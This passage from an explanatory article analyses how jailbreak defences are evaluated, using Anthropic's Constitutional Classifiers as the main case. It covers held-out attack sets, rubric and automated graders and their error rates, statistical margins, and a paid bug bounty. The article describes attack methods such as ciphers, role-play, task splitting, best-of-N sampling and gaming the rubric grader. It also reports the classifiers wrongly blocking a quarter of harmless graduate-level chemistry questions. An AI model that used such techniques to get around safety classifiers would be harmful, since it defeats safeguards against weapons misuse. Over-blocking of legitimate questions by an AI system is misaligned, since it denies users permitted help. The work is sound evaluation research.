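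Some of these disguises also appeared in the training augmentation. Sharma and colleagues therefore set apart 5,681 attempts built from steps and transformations that the augmentation did not use. Each attempt contains one of the same ten questions.

### Deciding whether an answer counts

Sharma and colleagues had thousands of answers about chemical weapons, too many to grade by hand, so they graded them against rubrics, which list the points an answer should contain. To make each rubric, they had a helpful-only model answer the plain question five times. A language model extracted the key phrases from each answer and grouped them by topic, leaving out words from the question and general safety advice. It then merged the five lists, keeping the topics that most of them shared.

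If the prompt might have led to a coded answer, one model call writes decoding instructions and a second applies them. For each answer under test, a third call counts how many rubric topics the text covers, after any decoding. A final call uses the question, the answer and the count to judge whether the answer really addresses the question. Separately, a prompted classifier removes refusals.

The threshold depends on how well an unprotected answer does. If a helpful-only answer covers $\alpha$ topics on average, a jailbreak needs at least

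$$\max\big(2,\;\lceil \alpha/4\rceil\big)$$

topics, where the brackets round up. This is the source of the paper's two conditions, at least 25% of the topics in a helpful-only answer and at least two distinct harmful topics. Most helpful-only answers cover about two thirds of the merged rubric. With 12 topics in the rubric, $\alpha$ would be about 8 and a jailbreak would need 2. With 18 topics, $\alpha$ would be about 12 and it would need 3.

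This threshold is easy for an attacker to meet. Two or three correct topics out of a dozen may be of little practical use, and the same grader's threshold was half of $\alpha$ when people attacked the earlier prototype for money. A low threshold suits a safety test because it counts partial leaks as failures. But a tangential answer needs few matching topics to meet it, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics sometimes fail to separate general information from specific instructions. They added the final call to the model because rubric counts alone had marked some answers as harmful that looked harmless on manual review.

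### Results

Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, so Claude's refusal training stopped only 14%. With the classifiers, fewer than 5% succeeded. Sharma and colleagues give the figure as 4.4% in the post that accompanied the paper.

The claim that the classifiers stop 95% of attacks can mean two things. With the classifiers, 95.6% of all attempts failed to get a harmful answer, including attempts that Claude would have refused anyway. Anthropic's later post, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, uses 95% for the share of attacks blocked among those that might otherwise get past the built-in safety training. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so that share is $1-4.4/86$, or 94.9%. The two figures are close because refusal training alone stopped only 14% of attempts. They would be further apart for a model that refused half of the attempts unaided.

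The costs look different depending on who is asking.

| Harmless requests or cost measured | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38 points more refusals |
| 1,000 chemistry questions from WildChat | 3.6% refused by Claude, a further 3.4% blocked by the classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark | 1.50% blocked |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% blocked |
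| Computation | 23.7% more |

On ordinary traffic, the classifiers added about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. Classifiers placed around a model can only add refusals, so the increase is not zero, even though Sharma and colleagues describe it as not statistically significant. If the same 5,000 conversations went through both systems, as the description suggests, the results should be compared conversation by conversation, and 19 added refusals imply an increase of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 2,000 to 6,000 additional refusals daily.

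The classifiers caused additional refusals about nine times as often for people who asked about chemistry as in general traffic, and they blocked about a quarter of the graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

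The extra computation comes mostly from reading prompts. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so roughly 97% of the text the two classifiers read was input. The estimate of extra computation uses token prices and assumes the classifiers read whole answers. It would differ for a service with short prompts and long answers.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two trained classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a classifier with instructions alone, with written reasoning, or with 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and used the least computation.

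The researchers also varied the classifiers' size and training data, holding the false positive rate fixed to keep the comparisons fair. Robustness rose consistently with model size across five sizes, and substantially with more training data. For input classifiers, larger models also had a smaller generalisation gap. Adding more kinds of transformation to the augmentation generally improved robustness, although this experiment used only a quarter of the training data. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion from HarmBench that training on several diverse attacks may be necessary for protection to carry over to other attacks.

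An output classifier could correctly flag a complete answer as harmful but stop it only after the harmful part had reached the user. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 complete answers to the jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.70%. Where only the output classifier had caught the attack, they cut the answer at the token where the classifier's score passed the threshold, and a language model compared the text before the cut with a helpful-only answer. In 117 cases, that text was already harmful.

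The output classifier acted too late in 1.17% of the 10,000 attempts, but its timing didn't matter in most attempts, because the input classifier blocked them or they got through entirely. If, for example, the output classifier alone had stopped 2,000 attempts, it would have acted too late in nearly 6% of them.

### Which prompts produced 4.4%

The paper and the post by Sharma and colleagues differ in how they describe the prompts behind the headline result. The paper reports the fall from 86% to under 5% on held-out attempts, which suggests it used the set of 5,681. The post gives 86% and 4.4% as results on 10,000 synthetic prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and does not mention a smaller set.

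The timing check makes the second description harder to accept as written. If the system blocked 96.70% of 10,000 attempts, at most 3.30% could have produced a complete harmful answer, which is less than 4.4%. At least two explanations could account for this discrepancy.

The 4.4% might be the success rate for the 5,681 held-out attempts, which would mean about 250 successes. If those attempts were part of the 10,000, at most about 80 of the other 4,319 could have succeeded, or 1.9%, and the generalisation gap would be at least 2.5 percentage points. Alternatively, the 4.4% might cover all 10,000 prompts and include answers that the classifier stopped too late, since 3.30% and 1.17% add up to 4.47%. But the paper says that its main evaluation was mostly of complete answers, which makes this reading less likely.

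Clearly, the 1.17% belongs to the 10,000 outputs and 5,681 is the size of the held-out set, but neither source specifies which set the 86% and the 4.4% come from. Whichever set it was, the fall from 86% to 4.4% is the effect of adding classifiers, not a generalisation gap. If the 4.4% leaves out answers stopped too late, the share of attempts that gave a user something harmful was probably above 5%.

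### How far the attempts were held out

The 5,681 attempts were not used to augment the training data, but they may have been used to tune the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' two thresholds by trying many combinations and choosing the one that caught the most attacks in "our jailbreaking dataset". They considered only combinations that raised false positives by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, and that kept false positives on single-turn WildChat questions to at most 5%. They do not say whether they excluded the held-out attempts from this search.

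Two thresholds can't be fitted to thousands of individual prompts, so the direct effect is probably small. But the permitted false positives can be divided between the two classifiers in different ways. If this batch of attacks tends to produce odd-looking answers, the search will favour a sensitive output classifier. A different batch might require a more sensitive input classifier instead, and more than 4.4% of those attacks would then succeed against the chosen thresholds.

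The developers also used the automated tests to choose training data, rejecting the loosely relevant attacks from their generator because training on them lowered the score. They recommend that others use combined jailbreaks as an evaluation set for "hill climbing", meaning repeatedly changing a system to raise its score. This is a sensible way to build a safeguard, but it also tunes the safeguard on the test, as in the earlier example of the developer who keeps the best of ten classifiers.

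The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones, which would be strange if the held-out attacks were simply harder. Sharma and colleagues give two reasons. First, the held-out transformations change the user's prompt, but the output classifier reads only the model's answers, and an answer to a newly disguised question may look much like the answers it trained on. Second, the held-out set was more likely to contain jailbreaks that made the guarded model less capable, and the model's poor answers may have looked more suspicious.

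The first reason means that these attempts were not held out in any strong sense for the output classifier. A proper test of it would use attacks that make the model *answer* in an unfamiliar form. The second means that part of the held-out set was easier to catch for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Filtering on a helpful-only model should have removed the most damaging disguises, but a disguise can make an answer worse and still leave it good enough to pass the filter. The attempts mainly test whether the input classifier generalises, and a score for the whole system mixes its performance with the output classifier's.

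Even the input classifier's result is hard to interpret for ciphers. Its instructions are to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, "regardless of the actual content", and any conversation it cannot understand. It should therefore block an unfamiliar cipher for being a cipher, whether or not the message is harmful. This policy is reasonable because an output classifier that receives only the answer may be unable to decode it. The successor system that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2026 evaluates the answer together with the conversation.

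The safeguard is meant to block some disguised harmless questions, the control $T(b)$ described earlier, as well as disguised harmful ones, $T(q)$. The part of the 95% that comes from ciphers therefore shows that the classifier recognises coded text, but it is not evidence that the classifier can tell when coded text is about chemical weapons. This may not matter much to the operator, since few people need to talk to a chatbot in cipher. It would matter for disguises that look like ordinary requests, such as fiction or translation.

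### Ten questions behind 5,681 attempts

The error bars in the paper treat every attempt as an independent observation. With a success rate of 4.4% and 5,681 attempts, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.044\times 0.956}{5681}}\approx 0.005,$$

or about half a percentage point. But the attempts share ten questions, around 568 for each if they are evenly spread. Some questions are easier to get answered than others. In the paid attacks on the earlier prototype, for example, one question yielded four successful reports and another yielded over 30. Once a tester knows how a question fared in its first hundred disguises, the next hundred add less information than a hundred new questions would.

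Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this can matter a great deal in practice. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research to red teaming. If $m$ is the average number of attempts in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number of attempts is

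$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho=0$, attempts on the same question are no more alike than attempts on different questions, and the formula gives $n$. When $\rho=1$, all attempts on the same question have the same result, and the effective number is ten.

Sharma and colleagues do not report the correlation, so any value here is an assumption. Take 0.05. This sounds small, but it allows large differences between questions. If attacks never succeeded on five of the questions and succeeded 8.8% of the time on the other five, the average would be 4.4% and the correlation would be just under 0.05. The calculation is then

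$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{5681}{1+567.1\times 0.05}\approx\frac{5681}{29.4}\approx 190.$$

The margin grows by the square root of 29.4, from about 0.5 points to 2.9. Other assumptions give other margins:

| Correlation within a question | Effective number of attempts | Margin around 4.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,681 | 0.5 points |
| 0.01 | about 850 | 1.4 points |
| 0.05 | about 190 | 2.9 points |
| 0.10 | about 100 | 4.1 points |

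More disguises for the same questions would hardly help. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of attempts can never exceed $10/0.05=200$. Ten thousand attempts would count as about 196. If the tester instead spread the original 5,681 attempts over 100 questions, they would count as about 1,500, and the margin would shrink to one point. Adding disguises is easier than adding questions, because a program can produce disguises almost without limit, while someone with knowledge of chemical weapons has to choose the questions and check the rubrics.

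The 2.9 points is a rough estimate. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation and recommends a model that represents the grouping directly. Ten groups is also well below the usual minimum of about 50 that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites for the standard formulas that adjust for grouping. With too few groups, those formulas tend to make the error look too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, the usual textbook method, can also fail when questions come in groups.

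The correction above groups attempts by question, which is right if the tester treats the ten questions as a sample of everything an attacker might ask about chemical weapons. A tester who cares only about new disguises for these ten questions can treat the questions as fixed, but then has to group the attempts by disguise. If the 5,681 attempts came from 30 unfamiliar disguises, with the same correlation of 0.05 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 545 independent attempts, and the margin of error would be 1.7 percentage points. Chained attacks are harder to group because two different attacks can share a step.

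The main result still holds, because a fall from 86% to 4.4% is far larger than any of these margins, and the classifiers clearly stopped most of the attacks in the set. The correction matters for smaller differences, such as between two versions of a classifier that score 4% and 5%, or a generalisation gap of two or three points. To compare two systems on the same prompts, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the error from those differences. A question that is hard to get answered on one system is usually hard on the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels out.

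The number of independent disguises matters most for universal jailbreaks, which the classifiers are mainly meant to prevent. Sharma and colleagues report that no single disguise got answers to all ten questions, but one could have got answers to nine, which would still count as universal. Suppose that the held-out set consisted of 568 disguises, each applied to all ten questions, and that 4.4% of the attempts succeeded. Then 28 disguises that each worked on nine questions could account for all 250 successes. Nothing suggests that the successes were so concentrated, but an average success rate can't rule it out.

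Even if none of the 568 disguises had come close to being universal, a persistent attacker might still find one that was. When an event does not occur in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, a standard rule that Kaur applies to red-team tests that find no failures. For 568 disguises the limit is about 0.5%, so an attacker who produced a thousand new ones might expect to find as many as five that work across the domain. Disguises that share steps are not independent, which makes the true limit higher.

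## How much the automated grader changes the score

Most of the success rates reported so far come from automated graders, because people can't read answers fast enough. If one person spent five minutes on each of the 5,681 held-out attempts in Anthropic's test, grading would take about 470 hours, and every change to the classifiers would produce a new batch to read. Grading answers about chemical weapons also requires expertise that few annotators have. Besides rubrics like Anthropic's, testers use lists of refusal phrases, fine-tuned classifiers or a language model with a short prompt. The choice of grader can change the reported success rate severalfold.

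### What counts as a success

The simplest grader searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a success, so it measures only whether the answer sounds compliant. A moderation classifier looks for harmful content, whether or not that content answers the question. Other graders check whether the answer is specific enough to use. Accuracy is harder to check because the grader needs something reliable to compare the answer with.

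In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort answers into five categories: refusals, off-topic answers, on-topic but vague answers, detailed but wrong instructions, and successes. For example, a model asked about physical assault might give an off-topic answer about online abuse, which many graders would count as a success because the content is harmful.

Liu and colleagues ran five attacks on four older models, with 200 harmful requests each. Five graduate students assessed the answers, settling disagreements by majority vote, and seven automated graders scored the same answers. The table shows the results against Llama 2 for CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in code and a cipher.

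| Grader | What it mainly checks | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | Relevant, detailed and correct help | 9.5% |
| String matching | Absence of refusal phrases | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | Level of hazard | 43.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | The harmful behaviour requested | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard | Breach of a safety policy | 24.0% |
| StrongREJECT | Refusal, specificity and convincingness | 8.0% |
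| PAIR's grader | Violation of guidelines | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Harmful content | 0.5% |

StrongREJECT came close to the human figure here, although matching totals don't prove that it picked out the same answers.

Human labels also depend on what the labellers are told to count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of graders, told its labellers to count an answer with incorrect instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply. Liu and colleagues count the same answer as a failed attack. A grader can therefore agree well with one set of human labels and badly with another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

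### Six graders on the same answers

In September 2026, Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers. HarmBench's grader is a fine-tuned classifier. The other five give instructions to a general language model:

- JailbreakBench asks for a single overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar applies three criteria, and an answer that merely expresses willingness to help can meet one of them.
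- StrongREJECT first rules out refusals, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the answer before judging them.

Mu ran all five on the same version of Qwen, modified so that it rarely refuses to process harmful text. Differences between the five should therefore come mostly from the grading method.

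The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. Three people labelled each answer, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, and 73 of those answers are successes. It leaves out explicit refusals, which are easy to grade.

JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT was second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3% on the first dataset and came third on the second. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar agreed with people noticeably less often on both.

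Overall agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. Four more specific measures are useful:

- *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real successes that the grader flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, or one minus specificity.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are real successes.

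*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JailMeter-Eva, a dataset of answers graded by people. On this dataset, the JailbreakBench grader agreed with people on 85.5% of answers, but its precision was only 64.7%, so over a third of the successes it reported were failures. In the same paper, a method that relied on Llama Guard marked every answer as a failure. It missed all 73 successes but still agreed with people on 77.9% of answers.

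Each dataset comes from a team that also built one of the six graders, which could favour that grader. But JADES did best on both datasets, including the one its makers didn't build. Mu set out to examine whether errors vary by attack family, but gives results only for each dataset as a whole. Although the graders ranked in broadly the same order on both datasets, a grader's error rates could still vary between attacks.

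A grader's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. Mu reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.0% for StrongREJECT on JailMeter-Eva. Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini on the same dataset and got 37.5%, because it missed about three quarters of the successful jailbreaks. Their percentages fit 314 graded answers better than the full 330, so GPT-4o mini may have returned no usable score for the other 16.

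### How false alarms inflate a low success rate

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of HarmBench's grader. The version that prompts GPT-4o mini had 79.70% accuracy, 52.68% precision and 80.82% recall. The fine-tuned classifier did only slightly better, with 80.30%, 53.45% and 84.93%. Since the dataset contains 73 successes, the percentages for the prompted version imply these counts:

| | Grader: success | Grader: failure | Total |
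|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| People: failure | 53 | 204 | 257 |
| Total | 112 | 218 | 330 |

The true success rate is 73/330, or 22.1%, and the grader reports 33.9%. Its specificity is 204/257, or 79.4%.

Suppose those error rates held for a safeguard that attacks beat only 4% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 40 would succeed, and the grader would flag about 32 of them as successes. It would also flag about 198 of the 960 failures as successes. The reported success rate would be 23%, and six out of seven reported successes would be false. The next table repeats the calculation for other graders, with error rates calculated from the published figures for JailMeter-Eva.

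| Grader and source of its error rates | Recall | Specificity | Reported rate when the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter (Huang and colleagues) | 94.5% | 98.1% | 5.6% |
| JADES (Mu) | 91.8% | 96.1% | 7.4% |
| JailbreakBench (Mu) | 75.3% | 88.3% | 14.2% |
| HarmBench, prompted (Huang and colleagues) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 23.0% |
| JailbreakRadar (Huang and colleagues) | 98.6% | 9.3% | 91.0% |
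| StrongREJECT (Huang and colleagues) | 25.7% | 96.7% | 4.2% |

JailbreakRadar flagged almost every answer, so it missed only one success, but its precision was 23.61%. (The text of *JailMeter* gives the precision as 29.09%, which is actually JailbreakRadar's accuracy.) StrongREJECT's reported rate is closest to the true rate only because its false alarms happen to offset the successes it misses. If the true rate were 20%, it would report about 8%.

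These error rates may not hold on another test, because JailMeter-Eva contains no explicit refusals. Against a strong safeguard, most failed attacks end in a refusal or a block, which even a poor grader can usually recognise. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts ended that way and the grader got all of them right. Among the other 100, it would flag about 32 of the 40 successes and about 12 of the 60 failures. The measured success rate would then be about 4.5% instead of 23%.

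Anthropic's rubric grader can't have had a false alarm rate like HarmBench's across the whole set behind its headline result. If a grader is better than chance, the share of attacks it marks as successful is at least its false alarm rate, even when no attack succeeds. Anthropic's grader marked 4.4% as successful, so its false alarm rate was at most about that. Many of those successes could still have been false.

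### Correcting the reported rate

If a tester knows the grader's error rates, the true rate can be recovered. Let $\pi$ be the true success rate, $p$ the rate the grader reports, $s$ its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. Reported successes include real successes that the grader catches and failures that it wrongly flags:

$$p=\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

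Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders, estimating their error rates from a human-labelled sample. In the HarmBench example, $(0.230+0.794-1)/(0.808+0.794-1)$ gives back 4%.

The formula gives a negative rate if the reported rate is below the false alarm rate. With the same grader, a reported 15% would be corrected to minus 9%. Researchers then usually set the estimate to zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but a negative result is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for this test or that the sample is too small. The formula also can't correct the results of a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the grader flagged no defects and people confirmed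 23.

The denominator, $J=s+c-1$, measures how well the grader separates successes from failures. When $J$ is zero, the grader is no better than chance and the formula is undefined. When $J$ is small, the correction magnifies every error. For JailbreakRadar in Huang and colleagues' test, $J$ is about 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes about 12.5 points in the corrected one.

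The human-labelled sample adds uncertainty even for a better grader. HarmBench's specificity of 79.4% comes from 257 failed attacks, so it has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. The correction widens this to about 8 points, so this uncertainty alone would give an estimate of 4% a range from below zero to 12%. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 4% one would require far more labels or a grader with far fewer false alarms.

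Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an alternative called PPI++ steadier in simulations. It starts with the success rate $\bar Y$ that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it using the grader:

$$\hat\pi=\bar Y+\lambda\,(p_{\text{all}}-p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{all}}$ is the grader's reported rate on the full test and $p_{\text{sample}}$ is its rate on the labelled sample. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to reduce the variance, so a grader that tracks the human labels poorly has little influence. However, the labelled answers must come from the particular model under test.

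### Errors that differ between attack families

Grader errors shrink the measured gap between success rates on training attacks and held-out attacks, even in the best case, where the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. The measured generalisation gap is then $J$ times the true gap. With HarmBench's prompted grader, which has a $J$ of 0.60, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.

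If the error rates differ, let $f$ be the false alarm rate for each group of attacks. The reported gap is then

$$p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{in}}=(f_{\text{out}}-f_{\text{in}})+J_{\text{out}}\pi_{\text{out}}-J_{\text{in}}\pi_{\text{in}}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed, so when success rates are low, it can easily be larger than the rest. Liu and colleagues didn't train a safeguard on any of these attacks, but if PAIR had been the training attack and the other attack in each row had been held out, their results would contain examples of both a false gap and a hidden one.

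| Target and held-out attack | Graded by | PAIR | Held-out attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CodeChameleon | People | 8.0% | 6.5% | −1.5 points |
| | HarmBench | 23.0% | 38.5% | +15.5 points |
| Llama 2, ReNeLLM | People | 5.5% | 15.5% | +10.0 points |
| | StrongREJECT | 14.5% | 15.5% | +1.0 point |

A developer using HarmBench's classifier would conclude that protection against PAIR did not carry over to CodeChameleon, even though human graders found slightly fewer successful attacks. With StrongREJECT, the developer would miss that the success rate on Llama 2 nearly tripled.

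How attacks fail probably explains much of this. When PAIR fails, the model mostly refuses, and refusals are easy to grade. CodeChameleon and ReNeLLM draw fewer refusals but more irrelevant or vague answers, which are easily mistaken for successes. A held-out attack with an unusual disguise may well change how the model fails as well as how often, so the grader's error rates are likely to shift when a fair comparison requires them to stay fixed.

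Each percentage in these examples comes from only 200 requests. Six of the seven automated graders are also listed with the same score for PAIR against Vicuna as against GPT-4o mini, which looks like a copying error, though the table above uses neither model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides separate evidence that the problem is common. It collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier on direct requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

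Those accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they shouldn't be treated as typical because the audit covers a difficult subset of answers. It includes only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, and people judged just 22% of them to be harmful. This leaves out the many refusals that graders get right. The audit is better evidence that errors depend on the attack and the model than that graders are useless.

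The same dependence can make a correction worse than none. Fiedler used one grader to compare two models on biology questions and found a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying one model's error rates to both could reverse the sign of the difference between them and give a confidence interval that excluded the right answer. Fiedler's models correspond to attack families here, so a tester who wants to correct a generalisation gap for grader error needs human labels from both the training attacks and the held-out ones.

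### One answer per prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Many tests record only one answer per prompt. The average over many prompts is a fair estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds, but it understates how often an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much scores vary between answers to the same prompt. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, sent the 10,329 prompts to 20 openly downloadable models and collected ten answers to each. StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1. For most prompts, all ten scores were the same, but for about a quarter they differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five they ranged from 0 to 1.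 Some of this spread may come from the grader, which was itself a language model.

How much repetition helps an attacker depends on whether success is spread across prompts or concentrated in a few. Suppose 4% of single attempts succeed. If every prompt has the same 4% chance each time, independently, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

$$1-(1-0.04)^{10}\approx 34\%.$$

If instead 4% of prompts always work and the rest never do, ten tries still succeed for only 4% of prompts. A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish these cases, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) finds that even three are too few to judge reliability. Making the answers less random reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), answers flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of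 19.4% at an ordinary randomness setting and 7.8% at the least random one.

If a system is guarded by classifiers, repeating a prompt mainly tests the model's refusals and the output classifier. An input classifier normally gives an identical prompt the same score every time, so an attacker has to change the prompt to change that score.

If a tester counts a prompt as successful whenever the grader flags any of its answers, each extra sample also adds another chance of a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 3.9%, the lowest in Mu's comparison, 100 failed answers would produce at least one false alarm about 98% of the time if the errors were independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that keyword matching, a crude grader, marked every plain harmful request as successful after 100 repetitions, and some of the answers it accepted were incoherent.

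Grader errors matter most for attacks that rely on many attempts. Best-of-N sends slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and keeps the most harmful-looking answer. In one of that paper's comparisons, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. Attackers can also target the grader deliberately, as some human testers did with Anthropic's rubric. The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. A person can check those answers in far less time than it takes to grade the whole test. This check catches false alarms, but not successes that the grader missed.

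## Paid and public human attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic published the results of attacks by paid outsiders on an early prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, and opened a newer version to public attack for a week. In both tests, unlike with a static attack set, people chose how to disguise their requests and changed the disguise when the classifiers blocked something.

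### The bounty

Anthropic ran the paid programme through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers. The programme drew 800 applications. Claude 3 Opus scored most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had tried jailbreaking before. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

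Over two months, the testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic told them how the safeguard worked. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much on a rubric as an average answer from a helpful-only model. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. For most of the programme, testers who submitted a report learned which answers had passed and could then try once more.

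Nobody recorded working hours directly. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into intervals of length $d$ and counted a tester as working in any interval that contained at least one query:

$$\hat T=d\times(\text{number of active intervals}).$$

They chose $d$ to fit the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's claim of "over 3,000" hours uses the bottom of that interval. Testers may have exaggerated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

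Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering the survey. The bounties averaged about $20 per estimated hour of testing, but only testers with successful reports received them.

### Results at two levels of detail

The testers submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues left out 28, mostly because they were not applicable or described attacks on the wrong subject, and analysed the other 85. At the half-detail mark, no report contained answers to all ten questions, but nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to match the detail of a helpful-only model, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester had answers to more than six across all their reports.

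The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends somewhat on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. Sharma and colleagues required detailed answers to all ten questions in the post about the bounty. If answering a majority of the questions were enough, the nine best reports would qualify if answers needed only half the detail, but none would if they needed full detail.

The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, arguing that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success, and the paper reports it, so his objection applies more to the headline than to the data.

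Sharma and colleagues' reason for caring less about partial success is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model. A person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the most successful tester, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

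$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77,$$

compared with 0.95 for someone using an unprotected model. Over $N$ steps, the safeguard divides the average chance of success by $(0.95/0.77)^N$. For 50 steps that is a factor of about 36,000. (The paper gives a median of about 100,000 from simulated runs.) For five steps it is only about three.

The model favors the safeguard by treating a failed step as final, since a real person could ask follow-up questions and try again. It also assumes that every attacker does as well as the best tester, which counts against the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, and it gives little reason to dismiss partial jailbreaks when the harmful task is short.

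The payment rules also affected the full-detail result. A tester earned the full reward for a question at half detail, so they had no financial reason to keep going. The paper acknowledges that some testers might have extracted more detail if Anthropic had paid for it.

The choice of questions mattered too. At half detail, about 5% of the reports analysed answered the hardest question and at least 35% answered the easiest. A bounty with ten questions as easy as that one could have ended differently. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

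### What the best reports exploited

The testers' attacks included role-play, gradual escalation, text inside images, encoding, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Some testers used other language models to help write their attacks. But according to Sharma and colleagues, the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited the rubric.

One method was to replace a harmful question with a harmless one about a related technical process. The answer could mention many of the rubric's topics without explaining how to carry out the harmful task. Another was to ask for very long answers, which cover more topics. One report combined the answers to four prompts, and only two of the answers matched anything in the rubric.

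If this is right, the results at half detail overstate how much useful help the testers got. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic reviewed the reports of attacks on its own safeguard and the paper reproduces examples from only two of them. It can also be hard to tell fooling the grader from beating the safeguard, since someone who knows the subject could apply a general answer to the harmful case, though the non-expert whom Sharma and colleagues mainly worry about probably could not.

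The testers also found a fault outside the classifiers. The service could send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered the cause. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifiers, which had made the right decision, but an attacker would still have received the text. Checking only the classifiers' scores on finished answers wouldn't reveal this kind of fault.

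### Why the bounty can't be compared directly with the automated test

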